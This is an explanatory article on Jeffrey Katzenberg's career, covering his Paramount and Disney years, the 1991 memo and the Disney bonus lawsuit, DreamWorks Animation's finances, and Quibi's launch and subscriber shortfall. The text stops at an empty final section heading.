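# Jeffrey Katzenberg's career at Disney, DreamWorks Animation, Quibi and WndrCo

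## Paramount and Disney, from low-budget comedies to the animation revival

Jeffrey Katzenberg (born 1950) is an American film executive who ran Walt Disney Studios from 1984 to 1994, co-founded DreamWorks, and led DreamWorks Animation until its sale in 2016. He later launched and closed the video service Quibi, and he invests in technology companies through the firm WndrCo. In September 2026 he announced an animation studio built on generative AI, software trained on existing works that produces new images, video, sound or text on request.

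The head of a film studio mostly decides what to pay for. Writers, agents and producers bring in ideas, the studio buys some of them and pays writers to turn them into scripts, and most of those scripts never become films. The most important decision is the greenlight, when the studio commits to pay for and make a film. Stopping after that is expensive because the studio owes money to a cast and crew, whereas dropping a bad idea earlier loses only a few writers' fees. The studio therefore needs to be satisfied with the script, budget, director and leading actors before it gives the greenlight.

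Newspapers rank studios by box-office gross, which is what audiences pay for tickets, but the studio earns much less. Theatres keep about half, by the usual rule of thumb, and the studio has to cover production, advertising, film prints, overhead and any share of the receipts promised to a star or director from the rest. Video and television sales bring in more later. A film can gross twice its budget and still lose money in theatres, and a studio can top the rankings in a poor year, as Disney did in 1990.

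### Paramount

In 1974 Katzenberg was 23 and earned $125 a week as assistant to the producer David Picker, according to Vanity Fair's *It All Began at Paramount*. Picker told him that Barry Diller, the chairman of Paramount Pictures, was looking for an assistant. Diller moved Katzenberg through marketing and several other posts, then gave him the stalled project of reviving the television series *Star Trek* as a film, which came out in 1979 as *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*. Katzenberg rose to president of production under Michael Eisner, Paramount's president, and oversaw films such as *48 Hrs.* and *Terms of Endearment*.

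*Work in Progress*, Eisner's memoir (Eisner and Schwartz, 1998), describes Katzenberg as able to find material, attract talent and get films made at reasonable prices. Keeping prices reasonable was almost a firm principle at Paramount, where Eisner had written an internal memo arguing that the idea behind a film matters more than the names attached to it.

### Cheap films at Disney

Eisner became chairman of Disney in September 1984, with Frank Wells, formerly of Warner Bros., as president, and hired Katzenberg to run the studio. The film division had lost $33 million in 1983 on revenue of $165 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The New and Successful Disney* (1988), and Eisner thought none of the live-action projects in development were worth making. But the previous management had left behind the Touchstone label, which let Disney release films for adults without putting its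 own name on them.

Katzenberg and Eisner brought the Paramount method to Disney. They started from a story rather than a star, had the script reworked under the studio's supervision, and cast good actors whose fees had fallen. For *Down and Out in Beverly Hills* (1986) they hired Bette Midler, Richard Dreyfuss and Nick Nolte, whose careers were all in a slump. Koepp's *Time* cover story from the spring of 1988, *Do You Believe In Magic?*, put the film's cost at $13 million and its US gross at $62 million. Disney then signed actors it liked and young writers for several pictures at once, a partial return to the old studio system. The average Disney film of 1987 cost about $12 million, compared with $16.5 million for Hollywood as a whole.

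Disney reworked these films in-house, but some of them began at other studios. The script of *Down and Out in Beverly Hills* came from Universal, which had decided not to make it, and Katzenberg found *Good Morning, Vietnam* languishing at another studio. *Pretty Woman* (1990) is probably the clearest example of Disney's reworking. It began as a bleak script called *3000*, about a businessman who picks up a prostitute, mistreats her and discards her. Eisner asked for something closer to a Doris Day comedy, Katzenberg gave the script to the director Garry Marshall, and Marshall rewrote it as a modern *Pygmalion*.

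*Three Men and a Baby* (1987) was a remake of a French comedy about three bachelors left in charge of an infant. Disney paid $1 million for the rights, a very high price for a foreign film at the time. Eisner and Schwartz recall that the studio negotiated for Dustin Hoffman and Bill Murray, either of whom would have doubled the cost of the picture. It settled on two television stars, Tom Selleck and Ted Danson, plus Steve Guttenberg. Danson refused three times before Katzenberg persuaded him. The Numbers' *3 Men and a Baby (1987)* gives a budget of $15 million and a US gross of $167.8 million. If theatres kept half, Disney received about $84 million, or $69 million more than the production cost, before advertising, prints and overhead.

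This film would also have made money with Hoffman in it, but the saving matters more for an ordinary success. A film that costs $15 million needs to gross about $30 million to return its production cost. One that costs $30 million needs to gross about $60 million, which a film with the audience of *Down and Out* would barely have reached.

Disney also limited its potential losses by having outside investors pay for its films. Wells found a partnership called Silver Screen Partners, which had raised more than $200 million from individual investors by the autumn of 1985 in return for a share of the films' revenue.

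Disney's bargaining was sometimes unpleasant for the other side. Selleck told Koepp that Disney could be "terrible to negotiate with", though he approved of the toughness. Disney held the screenwriter Leslie Dixon to a contract for a second script after her first became a hit, and she compared the experience to indentured servitude.

Koepp counted 22 of the first 23 films as profitable, in an industry where about three in ten made money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *January a Cinderella Month for Disney Studio* (1988), Disney had finished tenth at the box office four years earlier and second in 1987. It reached first place in 1988, so accounts that date this to 1987 are a year early. The film division's revenue grew to $876 million in 1987, with operating income of $130 million.

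### The memo of January 1991

Success made Disney want more films. In 1989, at Katzenberg's suggestion, it launched Hollywood Pictures, its second label for adult audiences, partly because two of his executives each wanted more authority and he was afraid of losing one. Wells objected that other studios had tried this and failed. Within three years, Disney's output rose from about a dozen films a year to nearly thirty.

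Disney had also begun paying for stars. *Dick Tracy* (1990), directed by and starring Warren Beatty, cost between $46 million and $50 million to make, plus a huge marketing campaign. Goldstein and Rainey (2011), in *Jeffrey Katzenberg's notorious memo*, write that it barely covered its costs, while Eisner and Schwartz claim it made a significant profit. By comparison, *Pretty Woman* cost $14 million, starred the little-known Julia Roberts and grossed $463 million worldwide.

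On 11 January 1991 Katzenberg sent his senior executives a 28-page memo, "The World Is Changing: Some Thoughts on Our Business", a title he reused for an essay in 2026. Katzenberg (1991) began by noting that Disney had led the 1990 box office but that its film profits were the lowest in three years. He wrote that first place meant only that "our studio did the least badly" in a declining industry. The country was also in a recession, which he expected to hit the film business very hard.

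Katzenberg thought Disney had drifted away from "singles and doubles", a baseball phrase for many modest successes, and into a habit of saying "yes, but", admitting that a star was expensive but calling it a great opportunity. Den of Geek's *The 1991 memo that predicted Hollywood's future* quotes his explanation of how costs rise. An actor who got $6 million for his last film reads that a rival is getting $10 million, and asks for $12 million. Each studio then needs a huge opening weekend to justify the cost, so it spends more on stars, effects and promotion, which raises the opening it needs next time. Katzenberg also thought that stars had become more expensive without getting better. Disney had paid Midler for her talent in 1984 and was now paying a "celebrity surcharge" on top.

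Katzenberg's main example was *Dick Tracy*. He defended it as a film that had done well, but argued that the studio should still stop making blockbusters because they took time away from cheaper films. He wanted the studio to focus again on the idea and the script. With a strong script, a studio can hire a less established star and director, or get a famous one to accept its terms.

The memo leaked almost at once, and *Variety* printed all of it. Mike Medavoy, chairman of Tri-Star Pictures, called it "self-serving palaver". Bill Murray complained on television about the memo's attitude to stars while promoting a Disney film, and Beatty stopped speaking to Katzenberg. A spoof that went round Hollywood replaced the word "passion", which Katzenberg had used heavily in his closing pages, with "greed".

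A former development executive made a better objection in the Los Angeles Times' *The Magic of Movies in a Confusing Hollywood*, which was that Katzenberg attached a disclaimer to every reform. He deplored big budgets while Disney had several expensive films in the works, and criticized the pursuit of stars while promising to keep courting Murray, Hoffman and Sylvester Stallone. He wanted new talent, but on long contracts. Eisner had a different complaint. He had agreed in writing with nearly all of the memo and warned Katzenberg never to let it out of the building. He also regarded it as a restatement of his own Paramount memo, drafted by a company speechwriter.

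Katzenberg's memo holds up well as a description of the cost spiral, but Disney never really tried the plan it proposed. The one big film that he said the studio must keep making, *The Rocketeer* (1991), had no stars and nobody taking a share of the gross, and it disappointed anyway.

The more damaging evidence came from a memo Wells wrote in March 1994, which Eisner and Schwartz summarise. In the first five years, nearly all of Disney's 35 live-action films had succeeded, and they earned almost $200 million a year before overhead. In the next four years, Disney released 76, of which 33 were profitable, and the business lost money after overhead. Wells blamed the number of films, because he thought one head of production could give proper attention to about fifteen a year. If he was right, star salaries were only part of the problem, and Katzenberg's own expansion caused much of the rest.

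### How a hand-drawn feature was made

Animation was covering the live-action losses, so outsiders hardly noticed them. Hand-drawn animation is made from drawings, one for each small step of movement. Story artists first pin rows of sketches, called storyboards, to large panels, and the directors rearrange them until the story works. Actors record the voices. Editors then film the sketches in order against a temporary soundtrack, so that everyone can discuss a rough version of the whole film.

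The expensive part starts only after that. Lead animators draw a character's main poses, and assistants draw the steps in between and clean up the lines. In the mid-1980s Disney's technicians still copied each drawing onto a clear celluloid sheet, painters coloured it, and camera operators photographed it over a painted background, at twenty-four frames for every second of film. *Oliver & Company* (1988) took about 2 million drawings.

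Animation studios edit a film early in production. A live-action editor can choose among several takes of a scene, but an animation studio has almost no spare footage because artists would have to draw it.

*The Black Cauldron*, a dark fantasy, was nearly finished when Katzenberg arrived at Disney. Children at a test screening found the climax frightening, and he ordered cuts. When the producer, Joe Hale, objected that nobody edits an animated film at that stage, Katzenberg took the film into an editing room and began to do it himself. Eisner talked him into stopping, but Katzenberg still got his cuts, which removed twelve minutes. Animators redrew scenes to cover the gaps, and the release slipped from Christmas 1984 to July 1985. One cut left an audible jump in the soundtrack. The film cost $44 million and grossed $21.3 million.

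### What changed

Katzenberg next had the animators moved from the studio lot to Glendale, a couple of miles away, because he wanted their offices for live-action filmmakers. The animators thought their department was about to close. It wasn't, and Eisner and Schwartz think the fright did them good.

The studio next turned to story. Walt Disney had personally held the plots together, and nobody had replaced him after his death in 1966. Eisner claims he made the decisive change when he looked at storyboards for *The Great Mouse Detective* and told the directors, Ron Clements and John Musker, that animated films would from then on begin with a script, as live-action films did. Katzenberg showed little interest in animation at first, but warmed to it through *Oliver & Company*, his idea for a version of *Oliver Twist* with pop stars singing. The film grossed more than $50 million in the US,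 a record for a new Disney animated film. He was soon holding a weekly creative meeting of at least two hours with the animation executives.

The musicals came about after David Geffen, a record executive and friend of Katzenberg's, suggested hiring the lyricist Howard Ashman and the composer Alan Menken, who had written the stage show *Little Shop of Horrors*. Katzenberg met Ashman in 1986 and offered him a choice of projects, and Ashman took *The Little Mermaid*. The songwriters worked in an office next to Clements and Musker, so they could all adjust the songs and scenes to fit each other the same day. *Beauty and the Beast* started as a straight drama, but after a year of script work, the first twenty minutes of storyboards were plainly too gloomy. Katzenberg brought in Ashman and Menken in the autumn of 1989, and they rebuilt it as a musical.

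Disney had been releasing a new animated feature about every four years, and the new target was one every twelve to eighteen months. Katzenberg's slogan was "Bigger, better, faster, cheaper". Peter Schneider, who ran the animation department day to day, replied in a December 1989 memo that three of the four were possible. He argued that good animated films came from throwing work away and redoing it, which costs money.

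Technology didn't make animation cheaper either. CAPS, a computer system that scanned drawings and let artists colour and combine them digitally, was estimated at $12 million but cost $30 million. Wells had predicted that it would cost double the estimate and never save money, and he was right, though it made the films look much richer.

*The Little Mermaid* (1989) had a budget of $40 million, a little less than that of *The Black Cauldron*, and has grossed $235 million worldwide. *Beauty and the Beast* (1991) grossed about $425 million and was the first animated film nominated for the Academy Award for Best Picture. *Aladdin* (1992) grossed $504 million and *The Lion King* (1994) about $968 million. Some of these totals include re-releases.

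Videocassettes brought in far more. Katzenberg at first opposed selling the old Disney classics on video because he feared that families would stop paying to see them in theatres. Bill Mechanic, who ran home video, persuaded him with estimates for *Sleeping Beauty*. Four theatrical re-releases over 28 years might bring in $125 million, but money received years later is worth less, and their present value was under $25 million. A video would earn about $100 million within six months. *Beauty and the Beast* eventually sold nearly 22 million cassettes, and in 1993 animation and video brought Disney's filmed entertainment a record profit of $622 million despite the live-action losses.

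Katzenberg also brokered Disney's deal with Pixar for computer-animated features and greenlit the first, *Toy Story*. Its director, John Lasseter, had started out at Disney. Its lead voice actors had also worked for the studio, Tom Hanks in the live-action film *Splash* and Tim Allen in the sitcom *Home Improvement*. The sitcom grew out of a night when Katzenberg took colleagues to see Allen's stand-up act, after every network had turned Allen down. *Toy Story* opened in 1995, after Katzenberg had left Disney, and grossed about $374 million.

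### Who deserves the credit

Much of the detailed testimony comes from Eisner, who published it after he and Katzenberg had fallen out, so what he says about Katzenberg should be discounted somewhat. Even so, Eisner credits Katzenberg with spotting problems quickly and driving the work hard, and calls him the "conductor" of the department. Menken told Eisner that Katzenberg "always had an immediate gut reaction" to new material, which always provoked you whether you accepted it or not.

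Others have strong claims to credit for parts of the animation revival. Roy E. Disney, Walt's nephew, asked to run animation when the new management had barely thought about it, and he and Schneider pushed for CAPS against Wells's resistance. Clements proposed *The Little Mermaid*, and he and Musker directed both it and *Aladdin*. Eisner singles out Ashman as the person who made the critical difference. Ashman turned the crab Sebastian into a wisecracking Trinidadian, which made room for calypso and reggae in the score, and he thought of giving voices to the enchanted clock and candlestick in *Beauty and the Beast*. He died in March 1991, before that film opened.

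*The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) had Katzenberg, Roy Disney, Schneider and the new computer system, but not Ashman or Menken, and almost no songs. It drew little interest from audiences, which supports crediting the songwriters for the revival. But *The Lion King*, with songs by Elton John and Tim Rice, did better than any of the studio's earlier animated films, so by then the department could repeat the form without the people who had introduced it. This comparison is rough because it covers only a few films, which also differed in many other ways.

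Katzenberg seems to have contributed mainly by choosing people and projects well and editing relentlessly. He recruited Ashman, agreed to restart *Beauty and the Beast*, and set a pace that the artists hated but met. He supplied few of the ideas that people remember from the films, but he seemed to be taking credit for those too, which caused trouble inside Disney. Schneider described his management as "a wheel in which all the spokes return to him at the center", and artists took their complaints to Roy Disney. Disney's live-action results are another reason to be cautious about how much credit he deserves for the animation revival. He worked just as hard on live action in the early 1990s, but without Ashman or Schneider and with twenty-odd films a year to oversee, and it lost money.

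## The break with Disney and the business of DreamWorks Animation

### The presidency

In August 1993, on a walk with Eisner during a company retreat in Aspen, Katzenberg asked for a bigger job. He came away believing that Eisner had promised him Frank Wells's post as president if it fell vacant. Masters (1994), in *A Mouse Divided*, interviewed both men about the walk. Eisner conceded that he might have given that impression but said he couldn't be sure. He also claimed that Katzenberg had wanted Wells to step aside at once, which Katzenberg called "complete nonsense". A month after the walk, Katzenberg gave notice that he would leave in September 1994, at a cost of more than $100 million in cash and stock. Eisner didn't believe he would leave.

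Wells died in a helicopter crash on Easter Sunday, 3 April 1994, two days after agreeing to stay for another seven years. At the Monday staff lunch, Eisner announced that he was taking over Wells's duties himself, without speaking to Katzenberg first. The two had dinner that evening, and neither raised the subject. On Tuesday, as Eisner and Schwartz tell it, Katzenberg said he would leave unless he became president, and Eisner replied that he didn't trust him as he had trusted Wells. They agreed to put the question off. Disney was about to open *Beauty and the Beast* on Broadway and *The Lion King* in theatres, and Eisner didn't want to lose him before then.

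Directors told Masters that Wells had been an expert lawyer who could handle complicated negotiations, and that Katzenberg had no such training. She pointed out that the board had hesitated over Eisner in 1984 for the same reason.

The strongest opposition came from Roy Disney, who thought Katzenberg was taking the credit for animation. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, the day after Katzenberg's departure, that Roy Disney had stopped short of threatening to resign. But Eisner wrote in his memoir that Roy Disney had been prepared to resign from the board, and said in a later interview that Roy Disney had threatened a proxy fight, a campaign to win shareholders' votes against the management. Eisner had an obvious interest in sharing the blame for an unpopular decision. Even opposition without a threat to resign would have worried him, though, because Roy Disney's resignation in 1984 had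 begun the campaign that removed the previous management.

Katzenberg made some effort to share the credit. When Masters wrote about *Beauty and the Beast* in 1991, he nearly begged her to mention Roy Disney. She refused because she had never seen Roy Disney at the studio or heard an animator speak of him.

In July 1994 Eisner had emergency heart surgery. Katzenberg learned of it only when he called Eisner's house to report a film's opening weekend. Newspapers then ran stories about Katzenberg's claim to the presidency, which Eisner took as an attempt to negotiate through the press. Eisner had meanwhile sounded out Senator George Mitchell and the agent Michael Ovitz for the job. On 24 August Katzenberg took a four-page memo on how he would run things to Eisner's office, where Eisner gave him a press release announcing Katzenberg's departure.

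### Two per cent of the future

Katzenberg's contracts of 1984 and 1988 entitled him to 2% of Disney's profits on every film and television programme that it put into production or acquired while he ran the studio. After he left, Disney was to pay this bonus annually for two years, then estimate all later profits from those works and pay him 2% of their present value in a lump sum.

Disney paid nothing, and Katzenberg sued in April 1996. In *Complaint for Breach of Contract* (Fields, Shephard, James and colleagues, 1996), his lawyers put the present value of the future profits at more than $12.5 billion, which made his share $250 million. They argued that old films can earn money for decades, citing *Snow White*, which had made over $500 million in profit from a video release in 1994, more than fifty years after it opened.

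Disney replied that Katzenberg had forfeited the bonus by leaving two years early, as Animation World Network's *Disney Owes Katzenberg* reports. The 1988 contract ran for six years, with a possible two-year extension, and his lawyers argued that it had expired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Katzenberg, Disney Lawyers Still Battling Over the Take*, Disney changed its position just before the case was due to be heard in 1997. It paid him about $117 million in a partial settlement and left a retired judge to decide the final sum. In May 1999 the judge ruled that Disney had broken the contract and that profits from merchandise counted towards the bonus, but he found no fraud.

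By then Katzenberg was asking for $580 million and Disney was offering $140 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Mere $440 Million Separates Parties in Disney Dispute* explains the gap. In 1995 Disney had paid $500 million for a partnership with an interest in 66 films, nearly all of them in Katzenberg's pool, and his experts used that price to value the rest. They also expected viewers to order any film on demand and the Chinese middle class to buy Disney videos in huge numbers. Disney argued that films lose value with age, that the video boom might not recur, and that new technologies might only replace existing sales. It also played down the Chinese market, although it was planning a theme park there.

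Both sides were partly right. Films did become available on demand, but DVD sales fell as that happened, and the decline later hurt Katzenberg's own company.

The 1997 agreement also set the formula for converting the judge's valuation into a payment. Disney would pay 72.5% of the valuation, less $77.5 million already advanced and $14.3 million in overpaid bonuses, plus $1.6 million from the sale of a radio station. At a valuation of $500 million, Disney would have paid about $272 million before interest.

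Katzenberg and Disney settled in July 1999, before the judge had set a figure. Geffen negotiated for Katzenberg, and Stanley Gold, a Disney director, negotiated for Eisner. The terms are secret, but analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Settles Up With Its Former Studio Boss* put the total at $250 million to $275 million, including the money paid in 1997. Under the formula, that total corresponds to a finding of roughly $305 million to $340 million, or less once interest is counted. The lowest of Katzenberg's three estimates had been $342 million.

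Disney could have settled for much less. Ovitz, during his brief time as its president, had discussed a figure of about $90 million with Geffen before the suit began. The dispute went to court instead, and Eisner had to testify about remarks, including "I hate the little midget", that he had made to his memoir's co-author.

### Three founders

Katzenberg started a new company within weeks of leaving Disney. He and Steven Spielberg planned a studio, and he suggested David Geffen as the third partner. The three announced it in October 1994 and later named it DreamWorks SKG, using the initials of their surnames.

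The founders together put in $100 million, about $33 million each according to *Dream Works SKG*. Most of the money came from elsewhere. The Independent's *Pipe Dreams* lists $500 million from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, a $1 billion line of credit from Chemical Bank, and $300 million from One World Media, a South Korean firm that got the right to distribute the films in Korea. Katzenberg called himself "the poor relative" and borrowed heavily to pay his share, because he would not receive his Disney bonus for years.

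The three men divided the work according to their experience. Spielberg had made live-action films, Geffen had built record companies, and Katzenberg had run animation for a decade, so he took charge of the new animation department. Some of its artists came from Amblimation, a small London animation studio that Spielberg already owned.

### From drawings to computers

Katzenberg first set out to make hand-drawn epics in the style of Disney. *The Prince of Egypt* (1998), a musical about Moses, grossed about $218 million worldwide, which was respectable but far less than *The Lion King* had made.

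DreamWorks also invested in computer animation. It took a stake in Pacific Data Images (PDI), a Californian company founded in 1980 that had made hundreds of commercials, and bought the rest in 2000. PDI's first feature for DreamWorks, *Antz*, led to a quarrel with Pixar. John Lasseter, the director of *Toy Story*, had told Katzenberg about his next film, *A Bug's Life*, and felt betrayed when DreamWorks announced its own comedy about an ant who defies his colony. Katzenberg said *Antz* came from a separate, earlier pitch.

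DreamWorks then brought *Antz* forward from 1999 to October 1998, seven weeks ahead of *A Bug's Life*. Steve Jobs, who ran Pixar, said that Katzenberg had offered to slow *Antz* down if Disney moved *A Bug's Life* away from the release of *The Prince of Egypt*. Both films made money, but *A Bug's Life* grossed about twice as much.

*Shrek* (2001), also made at PDI, set the studio's direction. The fairy-tale parody, whose voice cast included Mike Myers and Eddie Murphy, grossed nearly $500 million and won the first Academy Award for an animated feature. The hand-drawn films did much worse. *The Road to El Dorado* (2000) flopped, *Spirit: Stallion of the Cimarron* (2002) did modestly, and *Sinbad: Legend of the Seven Seas* (2003) lost $125 million. Katzenberg concluded that traditional stories told in traditional animation were a thing of the past, and DreamWorks stopped making hand-drawn features.

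Box office results support Katzenberg's view of the stories better than his view of hand-drawn animation. *Shrek* differed from *Sinbad* in jokes and tone as well as technique, and Disney's hand-drawn *Lilo & Stitch* did well in 2002. But DreamWorks had just lost $125 million and was unlikely to pay for another hand-drawn film to find out whether the story or the technique mattered.

The switch from hand-drawn to computer animation affected artists differently depending on their jobs. Story artists and designers carried on much as before. Lead animators still decided how a character should move and act, but they now posed a digital model instead of drawing, and DreamWorks trained some of them on the new tools. James Baxter, who had led the animation of Belle in *Beauty and the Beast*, worked on *Spirit* and then on *Shrek 2*. The assistants' work, which had employed most of a hand-drawn crew,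 disappeared because software calculates most of the steps between one pose and the next and a digital model has no pencil lines to clean up. Assistants couldn't easily find similar work elsewhere, because Disney was also cutting back and closed its Florida animation studio in 2004.

### Two films a year

In October 2004 the animation business separated from DreamWorks, with Katzenberg as chief executive, and raised more than $812 million by selling shares to the public. Viacom, the owner of Paramount, bought the live-action studio soon afterwards, and Paramount began distributing the animated films in 2006.

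Under the arrangement described in its annual report for 2012, DreamWorks Animation paid the whole cost of making each film (DreamWorks Animation, 2013). Paramount paid to market and distribute the film, collected the revenue from theatres, video and television, kept 8% of it as a fee, and then recovered its costs. DreamWorks Animation received what was left, sometimes several quarters after the premiere. If a film never earned back Paramount's costs, Paramount bore the shortfall and could not take it out of the next film's receipts, but DreamWorks Animation could still lose everything it had spent on production.

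This worked well as long as nearly every film was a hit, and for years nearly every one was. Katzenberg counted 17 profitable computer-animated films in a row. With only about two releases a year, the company relied on sequels to *Shrek*, *Madagascar* and *Kung Fu Panda*, whose characters it could also license for toys, television series and theme parks. Sequels were safer but more expensive, since the voice actors could ask for higher fees and a share of the receipts.

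| Year | Films released | Revenue ($ million) | Operating income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 650.1 | 171.8 |
| 2009 | 1 | 725.2 | 193.3 |
| 2010 | 3 | 784.8 | 166.8 |
| 2011 | 2 | 706.0 | 109.9 |
| 2012 | 2 | 749.8 | −65.0 |

DreamWorks Animation had its highest operating income in 2009, when it released only one film, because it was still receiving money from earlier ones. Given this delay, a good year was little indication of how the films then in production would perform.

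In his 1991 memo, Katzenberg had wanted Disney to rely on many modest successes, but at DreamWorks Animation he ran a company that needed big hits. Each film took years to make and had a very large budget, and the company made too few films for one film's success to make up for another's failure.

### The bet on 3D

Katzenberg thought 3D would help, and called it the greatest advance in film since colour arrived in the 1930s. In April 2010 he said that all his company's films would be in 3D from then on. The format made commercial sense because theatres charged several dollars extra per ticket. It also suited computer animation, since the film already exists as a three-dimensional model and the studio can produce the second eye's view far more easily than a live-action studio can.

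This forecast for the industry was badly wrong. Colour eventually became standard in film, but 3D ticket sales in the United States and Canada peaked in 2010, the year most people there saw *Avatar*, and then declined. 3D survived as a more expensive option for some big releases.

The company also tried to earn money outside cinemas, with mixed results. In the last quarter of 2010, it lost $15 million on an online world based on *Kung Fu Panda* and $10 million on the touring *Shrek* musical (Los Angeles Times, *DreamWorks Animation financial results show good news on ‘Dragon,’ bad on ‘Shrek,’* 2011). Write-downs made up most of each loss. An arena show based on *How to Train Your Dragon* took in $12.5 million in 2012 but cost $23.2 million to run and market. Television was more promising, and in 2012 the company paid about $158 million for Classic Media, which owned older characters such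 as Casper and Lassie.

### One film's accounts

*Rise of the Guardians* opened in November 2012 and lost money, even though it grossed just over $300 million, about twice its reported budget of $145 million.

According to DreamWorks Animation's report, the distributor typically received 49% to 56% of ticket sales in the United States and Canada, and 37% to 44% elsewhere. About two-thirds of the company's ticket sales came from abroad. If *Guardians* followed this pattern, theatres passed on between $123 million and $144 million. After Paramount took its 8%, about $113 million to $132 million remained.

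Marketing and distribution costs then used up all of that, at least for the rest of the year. Paramount reported no theatrical revenue from the film in 2012. DreamWorks Animation recorded $6.1 million from other sources, compared with $197.2 million from *Madagascar 3*, which had opened in June and grossed nearly $750 million. The comparison slightly understates how *Guardians* performed, because its video release was still to come. But a distributor has to spend heavily on any wide release, so a film that grosses two and a half times as much can return many times more to the studio.

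A studio records a film's production costs as an asset and charges them off gradually as the film earns money. When *Guardians* opened poorly, the company lowered its estimate of the film's total earnings, found that this no longer covered the recorded cost, and wrote down $86.9 million. If the $145 million budget is right, the company now expected to recover only about $58 million of it, though this figure is approximate because recorded costs also include overhead and interest.

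The same accounts included a $47.6 million write-down on *Me and My Shadow*, which was to have combined computer animation with hand-drawn shadows. The company had changed the film's direction during production. Abandoned projects accounted for another $20.3 million. Animation World Network's *DreamWorks Reports Q4 and Year End 2012 Earnings* quotes Katzenberg as saying that changes to the schedule would position the company well for the next two years.

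### Layoffs and the sale

In February 2013 DreamWorks Animation said it would let go 350 production staff, about 15% of its 2,200 employees (Gruenwedel and Tribbey, 2013, *No ‘Guardians’ at DreamWorks Animation, 350 Employees Let Go*). In January 2015 it closed PDI, the 450-person studio that had made *Shrek*.

Bad luck with one film explains only part of this. The company told shareholders that home video had declined for eight years, that more big films were competing for families, and that it expected future films to be less profitable than past ones. Investors had noticed these problems well before *Guardians*. A $100 investment in the shares at the end of 2007 was worth $65 at the end of 2011, even though the company made a profit and had no film write-downs that year.

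Comcast's NBCUniversal bought DreamWorks Animation in 2016 for $3.8 billion. The company had been worth about $1.5 billion at its February 2013 share price. The higher price makes more sense for a buyer like NBCUniversal, which could use the characters in its theme parks and on its television channels, and could distribute the films itself instead of paying another studio 8%. It could also absorb a failure like *Guardians* because it had dozens of other releases.

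Katzenberg stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of DreamWorks New Media, which held the company's stake in AwesomenessTV, a producer of online video for teenagers. He had left that job by January 2017.

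## How Quibi was meant to work and why it closed

Katzenberg got much of the idea for Quibi from AwesomenessTV, which DreamWorks Animation had bought in 2013. He had watched its founder, Brian Robbins, tell serial stories online in short instalments. He told Screen Daily that he had also learned from the novelist Dan Brown, who tells a big story in short chapters. Katzenberg had tried short video once before, in 1999, when he, Spielberg and two other filmmakers started Pop.com, a comedy site that folded before it launched.

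After DreamWorks Animation was sold in 2016, Katzenberg developed the project through his new investment firm, WndrCo. In 2018 he named it Quibi, short for "quick bites". Meg Whitman, who had run eBay and Hewlett-Packard, joined as chief executive and first employee.

### The product

Quibi offered studio-quality shows that could be watched only on a phone. A typical drama ran for two to four hours in total, split into parts of no more than ten minutes (Fortune, 2019). Quibi also made unscripted series and daily news bulletins. It launched with fifty shows and planned to add about thirty episodes a day, mainly for viewers aged 25 to 35.

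A subscription cost $4.99 a month with a short advertisement before each episode, or $7.99 without. Because of the pandemic, people who signed up in April 2020, the month of the launch, got 90 days free instead of the planned two weeks. In May, Quibi shortened the free trial to two weeks. Customers of the phone company T-Mobile got a year free.

Wide video normally shrinks to a strip when the viewer holds a phone upright. Quibi's Turnstyle system switched between a wide picture and a tall one as the viewer turned the phone, and both filled the screen. Directors therefore had to plan their shots for two shapes. Eko, an interactive video company, sued Quibi, claiming that Quibi had stolen the technology.

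Quibi offered producers unusually good terms. It paid the whole cost of a show but only licensed it. After two years, the producer could join the parts into an ordinary film and sell it elsewhere, according to The Next Web (2020). MacRumors reports that ownership of the show reverted to the producer after seven years. Katzenberg compared this to American television in the 1970s, when federal rules stopped networks from owning their prime-time shows and producers made fortunes from reruns.

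These terms helped Quibi sign directors such as Guillermo del Toro and Antoine Fuqua, but meant it would never own a library. Katzenberg had argued in his suit against Disney that old films keep earning for decades, yet Quibi's terms gave up that later income. According to Business of Business, Apple considered investing but was deterred by the licensing model.

### What the plan needed

Quibi raised $1 billion in 2018 and another $750 million by March 2020. The largest investor was Madrone Capital Partners, a firm associated with the Walton family of Walmart, with $200 million. WndrCo and the Chinese company Alibaba put in $100 million each. Disney, Sony, Viacom and other entertainment companies together contributed $145 million, about 8% of the total. Whitman invested $10.5 million of her own money and Katzenberg $5.5 million.

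Katzenberg planned to spend $100,000 per minute of programming, compared with an average of $10,000 for professionally made YouTube video, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. A two-hour series would cost $12 million at that rate. Most episodes must have cost much less, because Quibi planned about 8,500 of them in its first year. At five minutes each, they would have cost more than $4 billion at the full rate, while the programme budget for that year was more than $1 billion.

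To support this spending, Quibi aimed for 7.4 million paying subscribers after one year. Enders Analysis' *Quibi* (2020) gives a target of 16 million by the third year. Tubefilter (2020) reported that Quibi expected $250 million in subscription revenue in the first year. Quibi had also sold $150 million of advertising before the launch.

If all 7.4 million subscribers had taken the cheaper plan, they would have paid about $440 million a year, and Quibi's total income with advertising would have been under $600 million. Sixteen million subscribers would have paid about $960 million. Quibi therefore needed to get close to its third-year target before its income could cover programme spending at the first year's rate, and investors had to pay the difference until then.

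### The launch

Quibi launched on 6 April 2020, while much of North America was in lockdown. The analytics firm Sensor Tower first estimated that about 300,000 people downloaded it that day, and later raised the figure to 379,000. Disney+ had drawn 4 million on its first day five months earlier. Katzenberg said in May that Quibi had 1.3 million active users. Tubefilter reported that daily downloads had fallen below 20,000 by the first week of June.

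The 90-day trials began to run out in July. Sensor Tower estimated that 72,000 of the people who signed up in the first three days became paying subscribers, a conversion rate of about 8%. Quibi told Fortune (2020) that the report was "incorrect by an order of magnitude" but gave no number of its own. Another analytics firm, Antenna, put the conversion rate for first-day users at 27%.

Quibi had too few downloads to reach 7.4 million subscribers at either rate. It counted 5.6 million by July. Even if every download had led to a trial, that would have produced about 450,000 subscribers at 8% or 1.5 million at 27%. Quibi needed at least 27 million downloads at the higher rate and more than 90 million at the lower one.

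The research firm Kantar found that the number of households subscribing to Quibi fell from about 1 million to just over 700,000 in the third quarter, according to Global Venturing. Cartoon Brew's *QuiBYE! Jeffrey Katzenberg’s Quibi Folds After Six Months* gives a figure of around 500,000 subscribers when the service closed.

TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg’s Quibi Odyssey* cites an estimate from Apptopia, another analytics firm, that subscriptions brought in only $3.3 million in total. Half a million paying customers would have paid about $2.5 million every month, which is hard to reconcile with Apptopia's estimate. The subscriber counts may include T-Mobile customers on their free year, or Apptopia may have missed some payments. Neither correction would bring revenue close to $250 million.

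### The closure and the missing money

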